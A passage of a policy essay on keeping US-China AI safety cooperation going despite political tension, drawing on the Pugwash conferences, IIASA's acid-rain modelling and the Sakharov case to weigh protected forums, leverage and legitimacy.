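| Direct channel | The two governments | Announcements so far, with alerts and exchanges planned | Revived in September | No, the talks lapsed after May 2024 |
| Singapore | Researchers from both countries and elsewhere | Research priorities | Acceptable to both, but under new chip controls | It hosted a meeting during the 2025 tariff war |
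| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts | Regular reviews of research | Second edition published without American backing | Yes, it lost American support and continued |
| UN scientific panel | 40 scientists | Yearly summary | Appointed over American objections | Too new to tell |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior scientists | Joint statements | No official authority | It met in Shanghai three months after the 2025 tariffs |

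Gardels compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957. He credits Pugwash with helping bring about several arms control treaties. Those treaties took years and depended on members who could get their ideas to people in power. The AI scientists are at least as famous, but companies now know things about frontier models that most of these scientists don't.

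### The institute that lost its American money

In 1972, scientific organisations from a dozen countries founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which settled outside Vienna. Its first director was an American, and a Soviet official chaired its council. At the time, the United States was still fighting North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

The Reagan administration distrusted scientific ties with Moscow and ended government funding for IIASA in the early 1980s. The National Academy of Sciences, which had held the American membership, pulled out. But IIASA's members were scientific bodies, so the American Academy of Arts and Sciences could take the seat. It did so with private money, and Americans kept working at the institute. Government funding came back around the end of the Cold War.

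IIASA did some of its most useful work in the meantime. Its researchers built a computer model that showed where Europe's acid rain came from and what it would cost to reduce. European governments later used it to negotiate the cuts in sulphur pollution that they agreed in 1994.

The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* proposes an AI safety institute along the same lines, funded by both governments. It argues that spying never became a major problem at IIASA because the research wasn't secret, and that most AI safety research is public too. This is a good argument for joint research on verification or interpretability, but it wouldn't help much with tests of unreleased models. The article also suggests a less ambitious version, in which each country pays its own scientists and they meet once a year. That would be easier to keep going, since neither half would depend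 on the other government's money.

### Does protection give up leverage?

Critics of protected cooperation object that a government can't threaten to stop safety work if it has promised to continue it whatever happens. They also object that cooperation makes a rival look respectable. For example, a Chinese institute that helps the police watch dissidents might gain a good deal from a photograph with Western safety researchers.

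American scientists have tried using exchanges as leverage. In 1980, after the Soviet Union exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov to Gorky, the National Academy of Sciences suspended its joint seminars with the Soviet academy. Sakharov stayed in Gorky until the end of 1986, when Gorbachev let him go home. There is little sign that the suspension freed him, though it may still have been right as a protest.

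Cutting off AI safety talks would probably have even less effect. China doesn't need them to build AI, and if Washington stopped them over Taiwan or chips, it too would lose the warnings they provide. BIS faced a similar choice over standards and concluded that the harm to American security from staying away "far outweighs" the risk of sharing low-level technology with blacklisted companies, partly because other countries would write the standards without the United States.

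That reply is weaker when the rival badly wants something only the other side has, such as a way to improve its models' performance. An exemption should leave such things out, because they provide real leverage that would be foolish to give up without getting something in return.

Organisers can limit the respectability that a meeting confers by inviting individual experts, checking what their institutes do, and avoiding ceremonies. The Wolf Amendment already requires a similar check before NASA works with China. Beijing could still advertise the meeting. But an incident line offers little to publicise, and it would be odd to refuse a warning about a runaway agent because of who sent it.

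### Safe because nothing happens

Organisers who want a forum to last can also make it too cautious. They drop military subjects, then unreleased models, then anything a company might object to, until the members can agree on every sentence of the forum's reports but nobody outside reads them. Governments have no reason to close a forum like that, so it might well outlast more useful ones.

IIASA had a dull-sounding subject, but governments used its figures to decide how much pollution to cut. The organisers of an AI forum could check for similar influence each year by asking whether the members' work had led any developer to change how it tests a model, or any government to change a rule. If it has led to neither for several years running, they should take on a harder subject, even if that makes the forum more likely to collapse.
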